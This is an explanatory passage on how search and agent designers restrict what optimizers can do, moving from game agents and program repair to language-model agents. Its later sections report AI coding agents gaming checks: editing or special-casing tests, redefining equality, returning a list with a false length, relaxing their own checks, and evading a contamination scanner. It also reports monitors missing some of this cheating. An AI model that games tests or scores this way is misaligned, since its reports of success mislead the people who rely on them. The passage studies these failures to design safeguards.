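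Early exhibition matches also changed the rules more directly. Each player had an invulnerable personal courier instead of sharing one that opponents could attack. Heroes could then receive healing items at the front without interruption, which suits a team that attacks constantly. Neither side could fight Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward when defeated and often draws both teams into a decisive battle. A team that had learned under these rules had no need to guard its deliveries or contest Roshan.

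After players objected, OpenAI dropped most of the special rules but kept the limited hero pool. OpenAI Five then lost to professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in 2018. It had beaten a semi-professional team earlier that year, but the professionals were stronger, so the loss does not show how much the old rules had helped. In April 2019, after more training, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to nil.

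The interface still gave the agent advantages. A person has to click on each unit to see details such as its attack strength, but the network received this information about every visible unit at once. It could also choose an ability, a target and an exact offset in one step, where a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. The reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a human's, but Cook noticed that the agents interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. A reaction delay makes an agent respond later, but it doesn't make the response less accurate or make five players harder to coordinate.

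OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of its wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after hero selection. Excluding those games, it won about 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won 42 games between them, and Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten in a row. Even a team with a 10 per cent chance in every game would manage that only once in 10 billion attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a weakness that it could use repeatedly and that the limits on heroes and items had not removed.

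### Poker and the game-theoretic meaning of exploitability

Acting quickly gives a poker program no advantage, so its designers restrict actions only to make the game small enough to solve. In no-limit poker, a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Designers usually solve a simplified game, called an abstraction, which may allow only a few bet sizes and treat similar hands as identical. The solver finds an equilibrium of this smaller game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The designers assume that the strategy will also be strong in the full game.

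An opponent can bet an amount that the abstraction lacks. A simple rule is for the program to treat such a bet as the nearest size in the abstraction. Suppose the abstraction contains only pot-sized bets. If an opponent makes a pot-sized bet in the last round, the right defence is to call half the time. A bluff then wins the pot half the time and loses the same amount half the time, so it gains nothing on average.

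Now suppose the opponent bluffs with only 30 per cent of the pot. The program treats this as a pot-sized bet and still folds half the time, so the bluff earns

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35

of a pot on average, even with a worthless hand. The program would have to call 77 per cent of the time to make this bluff unprofitable.

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount that a perfectly informed opponent can gain against it, compared with what the strategy's owner could secure with the best possible play. If v is the value of the game to the owner when both sides play perfectly, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

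v − min u(σ, τ),

where u is the owner's average winnings and the minimum runs over every strategy τ that the opponent could use. This quantity belongs to a finished strategy. How readily a search finds exploits of its score is a different matter.

Adding the 30 per cent bet to the abstraction would fix the fault in the example, but adding bet sizes does not always make a program safer. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) shows that, in a poker game small enough to analyse exactly, a more detailed abstraction sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy. This happened both when the abstraction distinguished hands more finely and when it allowed more betting actions.

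A game with two choices on each side shows how. The numbers are the program's winnings.

| Program's play | Opponent makes a standard bet | Opponent makes an unusual bet |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | −1 |
| Bold | +1 | −5 |

The value of the full game to the program is −1, which cautious play guarantees. Suppose a first abstraction contains only cautious play and the standard bet. The solver returns cautious play, whose exploitability is 0. A second abstraction adds bold play but still leaves out the unusual bet. The solver now returns bold play, because bold play earns 1 against the standard bet and cautious play earns 0. Against a real opponent, bold play can lose 5, so its exploitability is 4. If the abstraction also included the unusual bet, the solver would return cautious play again.

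The simplified opponent in this example works like a flawed fitness function, and the extra action gives the solver a new way to take advantage of the flaw, much as finer control of acceleration did for the traffic agents trained on a proxy reward. If the abstraction includes everything the opponent can do, giving the program more actions cannot make it more exploitable, because the solver picks the strategy with the best worst case, and having more strategies to choose from cannot make that worst case worse. But real poker is usually too large to model the opponent completely.

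### What an agent can still do within the limits

AlphaStar's action cap and camera prevented it from controlling distant battles at once with hundreds of precise commands a minute, but they did not make its play human. It could select any set of its units directly, whereas a person selects them less flexibly, with a mouse or saved groups. Vinyals and colleagues saw little sign that it exploited this, which they attribute to its early training on human games. But some players recognised AlphaStar on the public ladder because recordings showed that it never used saved groups. It also made mistakes that strong players almost never make, such as trapping its units inside its own base with buildings.

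Canaan and colleagues argue that no match between a person and a program can be completely fair, because the two differ in too many ways. An interface limit can still rule out speed as the reason an agent won, if it keeps the agent from acting faster than people do in combat. To do this, the limit must cap the kind of action that matters over a short enough period, and the December 2018 cap did neither.

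Some newer agents avoid special interfaces. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays commercial games by viewing the screen and sending keyboard and mouse input, without access to the game's internal data. Using only the screen removes the advantage that OpenAI Five had from seeing every unit's details at once, but a program can still press keys as fast as its software allows and aim the mouse without error. When Korzekwa surveyed people in 2019 about when an agent would clearly surpass the best StarCraft players, he therefore specified human-level action rates and reaction speeds as well as screen input.

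## How designers decide how much to allow

DeepMind set AlphaStar's action cap after consulting professional players, then trained agents under looser and tighter caps to see how the choice affected performance. This approach works when someone already knows roughly what the limit should be. Otherwise, researchers have tried letting the search space grow, learning its limits from past solutions, and sampling it before searching it.

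### Starting small and adding structure

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the direct encoding that Clune compared with HyperNEAT, expands its search space as it runs. The designer supplies the inputs, the outputs and a scoring function. The first networks link inputs straight to outputs. Mutations then adjust weights, add links, or split a link by inserting a new node. The link into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it takes the old weight, so the network at first behaves much as it did before.

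Starting with a small network means tuning fewer weights at once. A network with six inputs and one output has 6 weights, and one with ten nodes in between has 70. Stanley (2004) argues in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* that evolution may not find a network that solves the task in a space with so many dimensions, even if one exists.

Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, tested their method by removing one part at a time. The task was to balance two poles on a moving cart. The full method needed about 3,600 evaluations on average. When the first networks had random structures instead of minimal ones, the search took more than six times as long and failed in 5 per cent of runs. When the networks could not grow, the search failed in 80 per cent of runs. Starting with minimal networks therefore made the search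 much faster but was rarely essential to success. The task suits the method, because very small networks can balance the poles.

Growing networks gradually rules nothing out permanently, since NEAT sets no upper limit on size. It only changes the order in which the search tries candidates, so it doesn't prevent an exploit that needs only a tiny network. Bohrer, Grisci and Dorn (2020) write in *Neuroevolution of Neural Network Architectures Using CoDeepNEAT and Keras* that NEAT "did not age well" because recognising images or text can take millions of connections and cheap computing has reduced the need for minimal networks. They worked with a successor, CoDeepNEAT, which evolves modules and, separately, the blueprints for joining them.

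### Learning templates from past fixes

SPR and Prophet search among patches that fit handwritten templates. *Automatic Inference of Code Transforms for Patch Generation* (Long, Amidon and Rinard, 2017) introduced Genesis, which derives the templates from fixes programmers have already made. *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches* (Long, 2018) reports on a later version.

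That version learned from 963 fixes in 356 Java projects. Each fix dealt with one of three errors: using an object that does not exist (a null pointer), reading beyond the end of a list, or treating an object as the wrong type.

1. Genesis sets aside a quarter of the fixes for validation and draws small groups from the rest.
2. For each group, it works out the narrowest template that could have produced every fix in the group.
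3. It applies each template to the faulty code behind each fix, counts the patches that result, and checks whether the programmer's own fix is among them.
4. It chooses a set of templates that covers many fixes without producing too many patches.

In one group, three fixes from unrelated programs each added a test for a missing object to an existing condition. From them, Genesis derived a template that adds "X is missing" or "X is not missing" to a condition, joined by "and" or "or". Because the three examples were simple, X may contain at most one variable, which must already appear in the condition. This template correctly repaired a fourth program, which crashed when it checked whether a missing list was empty.

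Step 4 is an optimization problem. Let y_j be 1 if the set includes template j, and x_i be 1 if the set covers fix i. Let C_ij be the number of patches that template j generates for the code behind fix i, and G_ij be 1 if the programmer's fix is one of them. Genesis maximises

0.1 · Σ x_i (over training fixes) + Σ x_i (over validation fixes)

on two conditions for every fix i that it counts as covered:

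Σ_j G_ij · y_j ≥ 1 and Σ_j C_ij · y_j ≤ 50,000.

In Genesis, a set of templates covers a fix only if at least one template produces it and the whole set generates at most 50,000 patches for that bug. For fixes that the set does not cover, the limit is 100 million patches. Validation fixes count ten times as much as the fixes from which Genesis derived the templates, because the templates were not derived from them.

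Long gives an example with four templates and three validation fixes. The table shows how many patches each template generates.

| Validation fix | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 264 | 40 | Over 100,000 |
| Second | 308 | 2,534 | 40 | Over 100,000 |
| Third | 24 | 80 | 40 | Over 100,000 |

Template 4 can replace almost any expression with another, and it produces two of the three fixes, while each of the other templates produces one. But any set that includes template 4 exceeds the limit in every row, so it covers none of the fixes. Genesis selects the first three templates, which together generate at most 2,882 patches for any of these fixes.

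The 2017 version of Genesis kept 108 of 577 candidate templates, and the later version kept 85 of 579. Long compared them with PAR's hand-written templates on 49 other defects of the same three kinds. He had to rebuild PAR's templates from their published description and says he made them as capable as he could. The later version of Genesis found correct patches for 24 defects, up from 21 in 2017. PAR's templates found correct patches for 11 or 12 (the thesis's text and table differ). Genesis repaired five of the 16 wrong-type errors, and PAR repaired none.

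The gap is smaller if only the first patch to pass the tests counts. That patch was correct for 16 defects with Genesis and 12 with PAR, because a wrong patch came first for 8 of the 24 defects that Genesis could repair and for none of PAR's. Learning from all three kinds of error at once also worsened the null-pointer repairs. Templates learned only from null-pointer fixes put a correct patch first for 11 of 20 null-pointer defects, and the combined set did so for 7. The combined set made up for this on the other two kinds of error.

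Genesis, like Prophet, learns how to rank patches. When Long replaced this ranking with a simple rule that favours templates that generate few patches, the number of defects for which a correct patch came first rose from 16 to 19. But the learned ranking reached its correct patches sooner, in 32 minutes on average compared with 54, and repaired one more defect overall.

Because Long had the developers' fixes, he could count what the templates excluded. The correct patch lay outside the search space for 23 of the 49 defects. For 11, Genesis had a template of the right shape, but the range of code allowed in its blanks was too narrow. For eight, it had no suitable template. The remaining four needed changes to three or more statements, which Long considers beyond any system of this kind.

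Learning the templates still requires judgement from the designer, because someone has to set the limit of 50,000, which Long did by trial. The templates also reflect programmers' habits. One template wraps code in a handler that discards an error and carries on. Two of the correct patches for wrong-type errors work this way, and they count as correct because the developers had done the same. In another program, the same template could hide an error that somebody needed to see.

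### Measuring a space before searching it

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) narrowed a space of image networks by measuring how good its typical members were. Their starting space, AnyNetX, has four stages of blocks. Each stage has four settings: the number of blocks, their width, and two numbers that fix the inner shape of a block.

They drew 500 networks of similar computing cost at random, trained each for only ten passes through ImageNet, and worked out the share of networks with an error below each value e:

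F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / 500.

They then looked for patterns among the better networks, turned a pattern into a restriction, drew 500 networks from the restricted space and compared the two curves. One round of 500 takes about as much computing as fully training ResNet-50, a standard network, five times.

| Restriction added | Free settings | Possible designs | Lowest error in sample (%) | Average error (%) |
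|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AnyNetX) | 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 39.0 | 49.0 |
| Same first shape setting in all stages | 13 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 39.0 | 49.2 |
| Same second shape setting in all stages | 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 38.9 | 49.4 |
| Stages never get narrower | 10 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Stages never get shorter | 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Widths follow a rounded line (RegNet) | 6 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 38.2 | 41.0 |

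The first two restrictions made the space more than 5,000 times smaller and left the errors almost unchanged. The third lowered the average error by about 6 percentage points. Radosavovic and colleagues also tried its opposite, stages that never get wider, which raised the average error to 63.2 per cent.

RegNet, the final space, derives block widths from a straight line. Block j, counting from 0, gets a provisional width u_j = w₀ + w_a · j. Solving u_j = w₀ · w_m^s for s and rounding s to a whole number gives the actual width, w₀ · w_m^s. With w₀ = w_a = 32, w_m = 2 and eight blocks, the provisional widths are 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 256, and the actual widths are 32, 64, 128, 128, 128, 256, 256, 256. The depth and the three parameters w₀, w_a and w_m thus determine the width and number of blocks of all four stages.

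A random draw of about 32 networks from RegNet will probably include a good one. Radosavovic and colleagues took the best of 25 random draws at each size and trained it fully. At about 600 million multiplications per image, a version of RegNet with one extra module had an error of 24.5 per cent, against 26.7 for DARTS and 26.0 for NASNet, even though most networks of this size were trained longer and with extra techniques. The evolved AmoebaNet-C, with 24.3, was the only network in the comparison that did better.

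The restrictions might have suited only the conditions of the experiment, so the team repeated the comparison with larger networks, longer training, a fifth stage and other kinds of block. RegNet outperformed AnyNetX every time. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, an earlier paper by Radosavovic et al., had used this kind of sampling to find significant differences between architecture-search spaces, which researchers had largely overlooked.

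The method measures typical networks well but rare ones badly. Removing designs can't improve the best one in a space, yet the lowest error in the table falls from 39.0 to 38.2. AnyNetX contains essentially all the RegNet designs, so its sample of 500 must have missed networks that good. It could just as easily have missed good networks that RegNet excludes. If one design in 10,000 were exceptional, a sample of 500 would miss every such design 95 per cent of the time.

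Radosavovic and colleagues left out two further restrictions to keep the networks diverse, even though both lowered the average error again, one of them to 40.1.

### Putting the limits under evolution too

O'Neill and Ryan later extended grammatical evolution so that the grammar itself evolves. Each genotype holds two lists of numbers. A fixed grammar for writing grammars turns the first list into a new grammar, which then turns the second list into a program. Suppose the new grammar has the four rules e + e, e * e, x and 1. If a mutation lists x twice, a random number picks x with probability 2 in 5 instead of 1 in 4. A mutation that deletes e * e prevents any program from containing a product until another mutation restores the rule.

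The finished program's score determines whether both lists survive, so evolving the grammar doesn't protect against a poorly designed score. If an exploit scores well, grammars that make it easy to write will spread along with it. The designer's hard limit is now the fixed grammar for writing grammars.

Encodings for numbers can adapt as well. In dynamic parameter encoding, which Nicol Schraudolph and Richard Belew published in 1992, the range that a string of bits covers depends on where the population has gathered. Four bits can cover the numbers from 0 to 15 in steps of 1. If most candidates lie between 4 and 8, the same four bits can cover that range in steps of 0.25. The search gains precision without a longer genotype. But if the best value is 11.3, the search can no longer reach it unless the range can widen again.

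### Published advice on encodings

In 1994, Charles Palmer and Aaron Kershenbaum, who evolved layouts for communication networks, listed their requirements for an encoding. Their layouts were trees, which join every site without forming a loop. The encoding had to be able to express every tree, nothing but trees, and each tree equally often. It also had to have strong locality and be easy to convert to a tree and back.

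An encoding can meet nearly all of these requirements and still work badly for search. Prüfer numbers describe a tree on six sites by four digits from 1 to 6, and the 1,296 possible strings match the 1,296 possible trees one to one. But changing a single digit, from 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 3, 4, 1, replaces three of the tree's five links. Rothlauf, Gottlieb, Raidl and others showed that this poor locality makes Prüfer numbers a bad choice for evolutionary search.

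Rothlauf disagrees that an encoding must treat all solutions equally. In his analysis of redundancy, he finds that extra genotypes help when they mostly represent good solutions, hurt when they mostly represent bad ones, and make little difference when they are spread evenly. An even spread is therefore the safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the answer, but a designer with some knowledge can bias the encoding toward the solutions they expect to be good, at the risk of being wrong.

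### Forbidding a behaviour or correcting the score

Researchers often say they restricted a search to save time or effort, or because of past experience, rather than to prevent exploits. Whitley limited the circuits and OpenAI limited the Dota 2 items to save time or effort, while Lohn gave the antenna four identical arms because of past experience.

Designers more often responded to an exploit by correcting the score or the simulator, as Sims and Real's team did, than by restricting the encoding. An encoding can forbid an exploit only if the exploit has a feature that good solutions lack. Constants in AutoML-Zero's programs were not such a feature, but small size came closer to being one in Cheney's soft robots.

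### Checking what a restriction removes

Koza asked users of genetic programming to make sure that the functions and inputs they supply can express a solution, a requirement he called sufficiency. A designer can test this by writing the genotype of a known good solution by hand, decoding it and scoring the result. If no such genotype exists, the restriction is too tight, as with the multiplexer grammar that allowed only two tests. If the genotype exists but an exploit outscores it, the problem is the scoring. If it scores best and the search still never finds it, the problem is the search or which solutions the encoding makes common. Long's count of fixes outside the search space repeated the first of these checks 49 times.

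This test covers only solutions that somebody already knows. An encoding for two-wheeled robots could pass because it can express the textbook controller, yet still exclude the spinning robots that Watson and Ficici's search discovered. To find such losses, researchers also need to search the wider space and have people sort its high scorers into exploits and good designs. They rarely do this. Long checked for the known repairs for his defects, and Radosavovic and colleagues compared samples too small to reveal rare designs.

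Searching without the restriction takes a lot of computing, which is often why the designer restricted the search. A designer could instead reserve perhaps a tenth of the computing for an unrestricted run. If that run found a design that beat the restricted search and held up under inspection, the designer would know that the restriction was hurting the results. Finding no such design would be much weaker evidence that the restriction was harmless, because a short run can miss good designs that are rare.

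## Whether limiting what language-model agents can do remains a safeguard

NEAT searches growing networks, Genesis searches filled-in templates, and RegNet searches stacks of blocks, so a person can describe each search space in advance. A language model that writes ordinary code has no comparable boundary, because a program can carry out almost any computation. Constrained decoding can ensure that the code is valid, but most exploits are valid programs too. The limits that still matter are on which files the model may change, which tools it may call, and what it can learn about the scoring.

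These limits matter most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, reads the result, and writes the next command. The harness is the software that runs this loop, including the model's instructions and tools.

### Why limiting the text is not enough

When the genotype is text, a designer might restrict how much of it can change at a time. Wahi points out that this does not limit how much the behaviour changes, because one added line can alter a model's output greatly while a long addition may do little. In one production system, an automatic search revised the instructions of a model that looked for defects, and a second model judged its explanations. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise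 at identifying defects.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) hardly restricts the text of a coding agent's harness. It freezes only the small interface that its evaluator needs and lets evolution rewrite the rest, including the instructions, tools and checks. The main remaining restriction is on information, since the agent sees the task but not the attack that will test whether its code is secure.

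With so much freedom, the agent's harness can pass more functional tests by relaxing one of its own checks, so the team scored function and security separately. Together, the scores set a minimum and maximum for the share of programs that are both functional and secure. If 70 per cent work and 60 per cent are secure, between 30 and 60 per cent are both. Searching for function alone improved security only marginally. The full method, which kept optimizing for both scores, beat other ways of evolving a harness by more than 10 per cent on two secure-coding benchmarks.

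### AlphaEvolve and a list with a false length

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary search in which language models supply the mutations. In each cycle it picks a program from its collection, asks a model to propose changes to the code, runs the result and stores it with its score. Users can limit the models to rewriting marked blocks of a program. They also supply the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

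*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They set up more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers. They often ran into exploits, even though the evaluation function was out of the system's reach. In one exploit, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

In Python, the language AlphaEvolve uses, a program can define its own kind of list and set the length that the list gives. Suppose a user wants to find as many points as possible that meet some condition. The evaluation function checks every point in the list a program returns and uses the list's length as the score. A program could return three valid points in a list that gives its length as a million. The evaluation function would run exactly as the user wrote it and return a score of a million.

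Protecting the scorer's code does not prevent this exploit, because the exploit is in the answer, which the scorer has to receive. The user can prevent it by restricting the form of the answer. If the evaluation function accepts only plain numbers, builds its own list from them and counts the entries, a false length has no effect. This restriction excludes no honest answers, since any set of points can be written as plain numbers, but someone has to think of it first.

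Bäuerle and colleagues had tried to anticipate such gaps by having a language model check the user's set-up, before a long run, for patterns that had led to exploits in earlier experiments. It caught many common patterns, but new exploits kept appearing once evolution began. The mathematicians therefore tended to start with a short run, correct any problems it revealed and start again. The researchers work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, so their account of its failures is more persuasive than their account of its successes. They describe exploits as frequent but don't give a rate.

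The choice of what to evolve still affected the results. One long-standing problem in geometry is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Experienced users got better results when AlphaEvolve evolved a time-limited search procedure and its starting points than when they asked it for the spheres' positions directly. Like a generative encoding, a search procedure can place many spheres with one rule.

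### Scoring outside the agent's reach

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can improve the harness of a second, fixed model. At first, the harness lets the second model only run commands and submit an answer. The agent can rewrite the harness over up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. After each round, the second model attempts 160 practice tasks in web search, office work and general assistance. The final score comes from 448 other tasks.

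The agent can read the second model's attempts, the scores and even the expected answers to the practice tasks so that it can diagnose failures. The agent can write only to the harness and a scratch folder. When the second model attempts a task, it receives a read-only copy of the harness, the task without its answer, and an empty workspace. The scoring code, the task lists and the count of rounds stay on a machine outside the agent's sandbox.

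This arrangement stops the agent from editing its score, but the agent could still read the practice answers and copy them into the harness. Copied answers would not help on the 448 final tasks, which the agent never sees and which run only after the harness is frozen. Three models whose runs the team traced in detail scored 3.5 to 7.2 points lower with their frozen harnesses on the final tasks than on the practice tasks. Some of that gap may come from changes that helped only with the practice tasks, but the final tasks may also be harder.

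A ban on web access would have prevented another exploit, finding the benchmark's answers online. It would also have made the search tasks nearly impossible. The second model scored 11.7 on them with the starting harness, which had no web tools. The best evolved harness, by Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.5. Web tools probably account for much of that gain, although the agents also changed other parts of the harness.

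Huang and colleagues therefore kept the web open, scanned the returned content for known benchmark material, and gave a zero to any attempt that received some. Another model then audited the complete record of every run for signs that an agent had tried to get around the scanner. Among the nine models tested, the audit found such signs only in MiniMax M3. The researchers changed the affected attempts to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's score, which still placed it fifth.

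Good harnesses were still possible under the limit on writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness scored 46.3 overall, compared with 29.7 for the starting harness and 47.5 for a combination of harnesses that people had built for each kind of task. These figures come from one run per model, so small differences between models mean little.

Free-form code is also a fragile genotype. Qwen3.6-27B had raised its practice score to 49.7 when one faulty edit to its answer checker crashed 159 of the 160 tasks and cut the score to 0.3. It repaired the fault but never got back to 49.7, and it submitted a harness that scored 45.4, although the rules allowed it to restore the better version.

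### Tests that no honest program can pass

A person usually has to judge whether a patch is correct or only plausible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this step by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. If the task is to square a number, for example, a test might require 5 for an input of 2. A program that passes must have departed from the task, so the pass rate measures cheating and should ideally be zero.

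The team changed the tests in two ways. One version gives a single test a wrong expected result. The other keeps the right test and adds a second that contradicts it, so that, for example, the same input must give both 4 and 5. A language model wrote the changes for 103 short programming problems from one existing benchmark and 349 tasks from another, SWE-bench, which uses bug reports from large projects. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any changed test that the original correct patch could pass, or that the program passed with no patch.

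The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the large-project tasks that had one wrong test, and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It had tools for running commands and editing files in these projects, and more elaborate tools raised both honest success and cheating. On short problems with one wrong test, where it could only submit code, it passed 2.9 per cent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the tools may explain only part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

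Hiding the tests, as SWE-bench normally does, brought cheating close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs that accommodated many possible expectations, which is hardly deliberate cheating. But the agents solved fewer of the unaltered tasks when they could not see the tests, because tests also help honest programmers by showing what format a result should have and whether a change has broken something.

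Read-only tests were a compromise that restored honest success and blocked edits to the test files, but some agents had other ways to pass. A program can recognise the test's input and return the expected output, or count its calls and give a different answer the second time. It can also redefine equality so that every comparison succeeds, an exploit much like AlphaEvolve's list.

How much it helps to make test files read-only depends on the model. On contradictory tests, more than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models consisted of editing the tests, so read-only files would prevent most of it unless the models switched methods. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods for more than 14 per cent of their cheating. Read-only files would block only one of these methods, and the other three accounted for at least 42 per cent of the cheating.

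Zhong and colleagues also tried two measures that left the agents' access unchanged. They worded the instructions more strictly, and they let agents end an attempt by asking for a person when the task seemed faulty. The table shows the effect on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before (%) | Cheating after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
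| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85 | 33 |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop | Large projects | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The option to stop gives the agent an extra choice instead of restricting it. Without this option, an agent that recognised the fault still had to go through its remaining rounds, with a failure message after each submission. With it, GPT-5 usually took the honest course and stopped, though honest success on the unaltered tasks fell slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it is not a general remedy.

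Allowing several submissions had a smaller effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the pass rate on the unaltered large-project tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent. In ordinary work, few tests contradict the task. If 5 tasks in every 100 had contradictory tests, several attempts would add about three passes on the other 95 and 0.25 cheats on the 5. This comparison may make several attempts look better than they are, because some passes on the unaltered tasks were also cheats. When the team inspected some that a monitoring model had flagged, most involved edited tests or code written for a particular test.

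The monitoring models were a weak safeguard on complex work. They caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the large projects.

### What wider access adds to a search

All the models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025 or earlier. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares how one model performs under narrow and wide access. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii.

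In the narrow set-up, OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, prompted GPT-5.2-Codex for new code and received a single reply each time. In the wide set-up, which the team built and named Vesper, the same model worked as an agent that could read files, run its code and correct mistakes before submitting. Both had a budget of 40 million tokens. OpenEvolve reached 2.541, while Vesper reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634.

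Vesper's wide set-up produced the better packing, but without a check for exploits it also recorded impossible scores above 10 billion. OpenEvolve recorded no impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues do not describe how the rejected programs worked, but they mention that each agent's copy of the project contained the evaluation code, which AlphaEvolve keeps out of reach.

A little geometry is enough to dismiss a score of 10 billion. The circles do not overlap, so their total area cannot exceed that of the square:

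π · Σ r² ≤ 1.

For any 26 numbers, the square of the sum is at most 26 times the sum of the squares. Therefore

(Σ r)² ≤ 26 · Σ r² ≤ 26 / π, and Σ r ≤ 2.88.

When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as when a second model inspected each program for exploits. This cutoff would still miss modest cheating, such as a false score of 2.7. A separate checker could rule that out by testing all 325 pairs of circles for overlap and checking that each circle stays within the four sides, provided that it received the circles as plain numbers and ran where the agent could not tamper with it.

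The second model rejected about 8 per cent of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs as exploits. The share was 16.6 per cent when the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, and this access did not improve their best score. It rejected none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and the paper concludes that more capable models need more checking. Two models, one task and two runs per set-up are weak evidence of a trend. The extra capability also made very little difference to the score. Without the second model's inspections, the smaller model reached 2.63598 for $42, and GPT-5.2-Codex reached 2.63599 for $391.

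In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Training evidently affects how readily a model exploits a gap, as well as whether it can.

### The case for narrow systems

Some researchers would build limits into the design of AI systems instead of adding them around a general agent. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised services could together provide what people want from a general system, without a single agent that pursues broad goals. A service that only translates documents does not need a bank password, so a fault in it can do only limited damage.

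Evo-Bench gives some evidence that specialisation need not reduce performance much. A combination of human-built harnesses, each for a separate kind of task, narrowly beat every evolved harness overall. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at a similar structure by itself, using a router that sent each task to its own instructions and tools. Huang and colleagues regard this as a shortcut, because they had hoped for mechanisms that work across all the tasks. A designer who wants narrow permissions might prefer the router, since each branch needs only its own tools. On general tasks, though, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max both scored 59.4, against 56.3 for the human-built specialised harness.

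Typed tools apply the same principle within one agent. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds only through a tool that accepts an order number and an amount of up to £50, and that works at most 100 times a day. The agent cannot refund more than £5,000 a day, whatever the model writes. An agent with a general command line and the password to the payments system has no such limit. The drawback of the restriction is that a customer who is owed £80 has to wait for a person. In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol added a limit of this kind to its own harness, a guard that stopped the second model from sending emails when the task asked only for drafts.

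The most ambitious version requires a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The bound on the circles is a small example of such a proof, and it holds for every program any model could write, including exploits nobody has imagined.

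The proof works because the geometry of circles in a square is exact and complete. A proof about a robot would need a model of friction, and the friction model failed when Lipson and Pollack's robots slipped. A proof that an agent's emails will not mislead anyone would need a model of the readers. The guarantee covers only what the world model describes correctly, so a proof about an agent that writes to people or changes a company's records would need a much larger model than a packing problem does. Refund limits and read-only files are easier to design because they restrict the agent's actions without requiring the designer to predict all the consequences.

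### The case against relying on restriction

The first objection is that people use general agents because they can do many things. The experiments support this. Evo-Bench required web access, hiding the tests lowered honest success in ImpossibleBench, and the agent with fewer permissions found worse packings in the circle problem. If a company forbids everything dangerous, its employees may switch to a less restricted product.

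But the same experiments show that how much a restriction hinders honest work depends on what it removes. Keeping the scoring code on a separate machine doesn't hinder an honest agent at all. Read-only tests hinder it little in ImpossibleBench, because editing the tests was never part of the job. Removing web access or hiding the tests takes away something that honest work uses. Designers can therefore start by removing permissions that only an exploit would need.

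A second objection is that a series of permitted steps can have a forbidden result. Suppose an office agent may read customer records and send emails. Both tools are useful, but the agent can leak private data by reading a record and emailing it to the wrong person, with calls that each have the right form. A designer can't review every possible sequence of calls, because 20 tools allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten calls, even if each tool can be called in only one way.

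A rule can apply to a sequence of calls instead of a single call, for example by blocking outgoing email once the agent has read a private record. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending customers their own details. Evo-Bench handled a similar combination by dividing the work instead. The agent that saw the practice answers could write the harness but did not attempt the tasks, and the model that attempted the tasks never saw the answers. Because the final tasks were unseen, passing the answers along earned no reward. This design works only if somebody has recognised the dangerous combination and can split it up.

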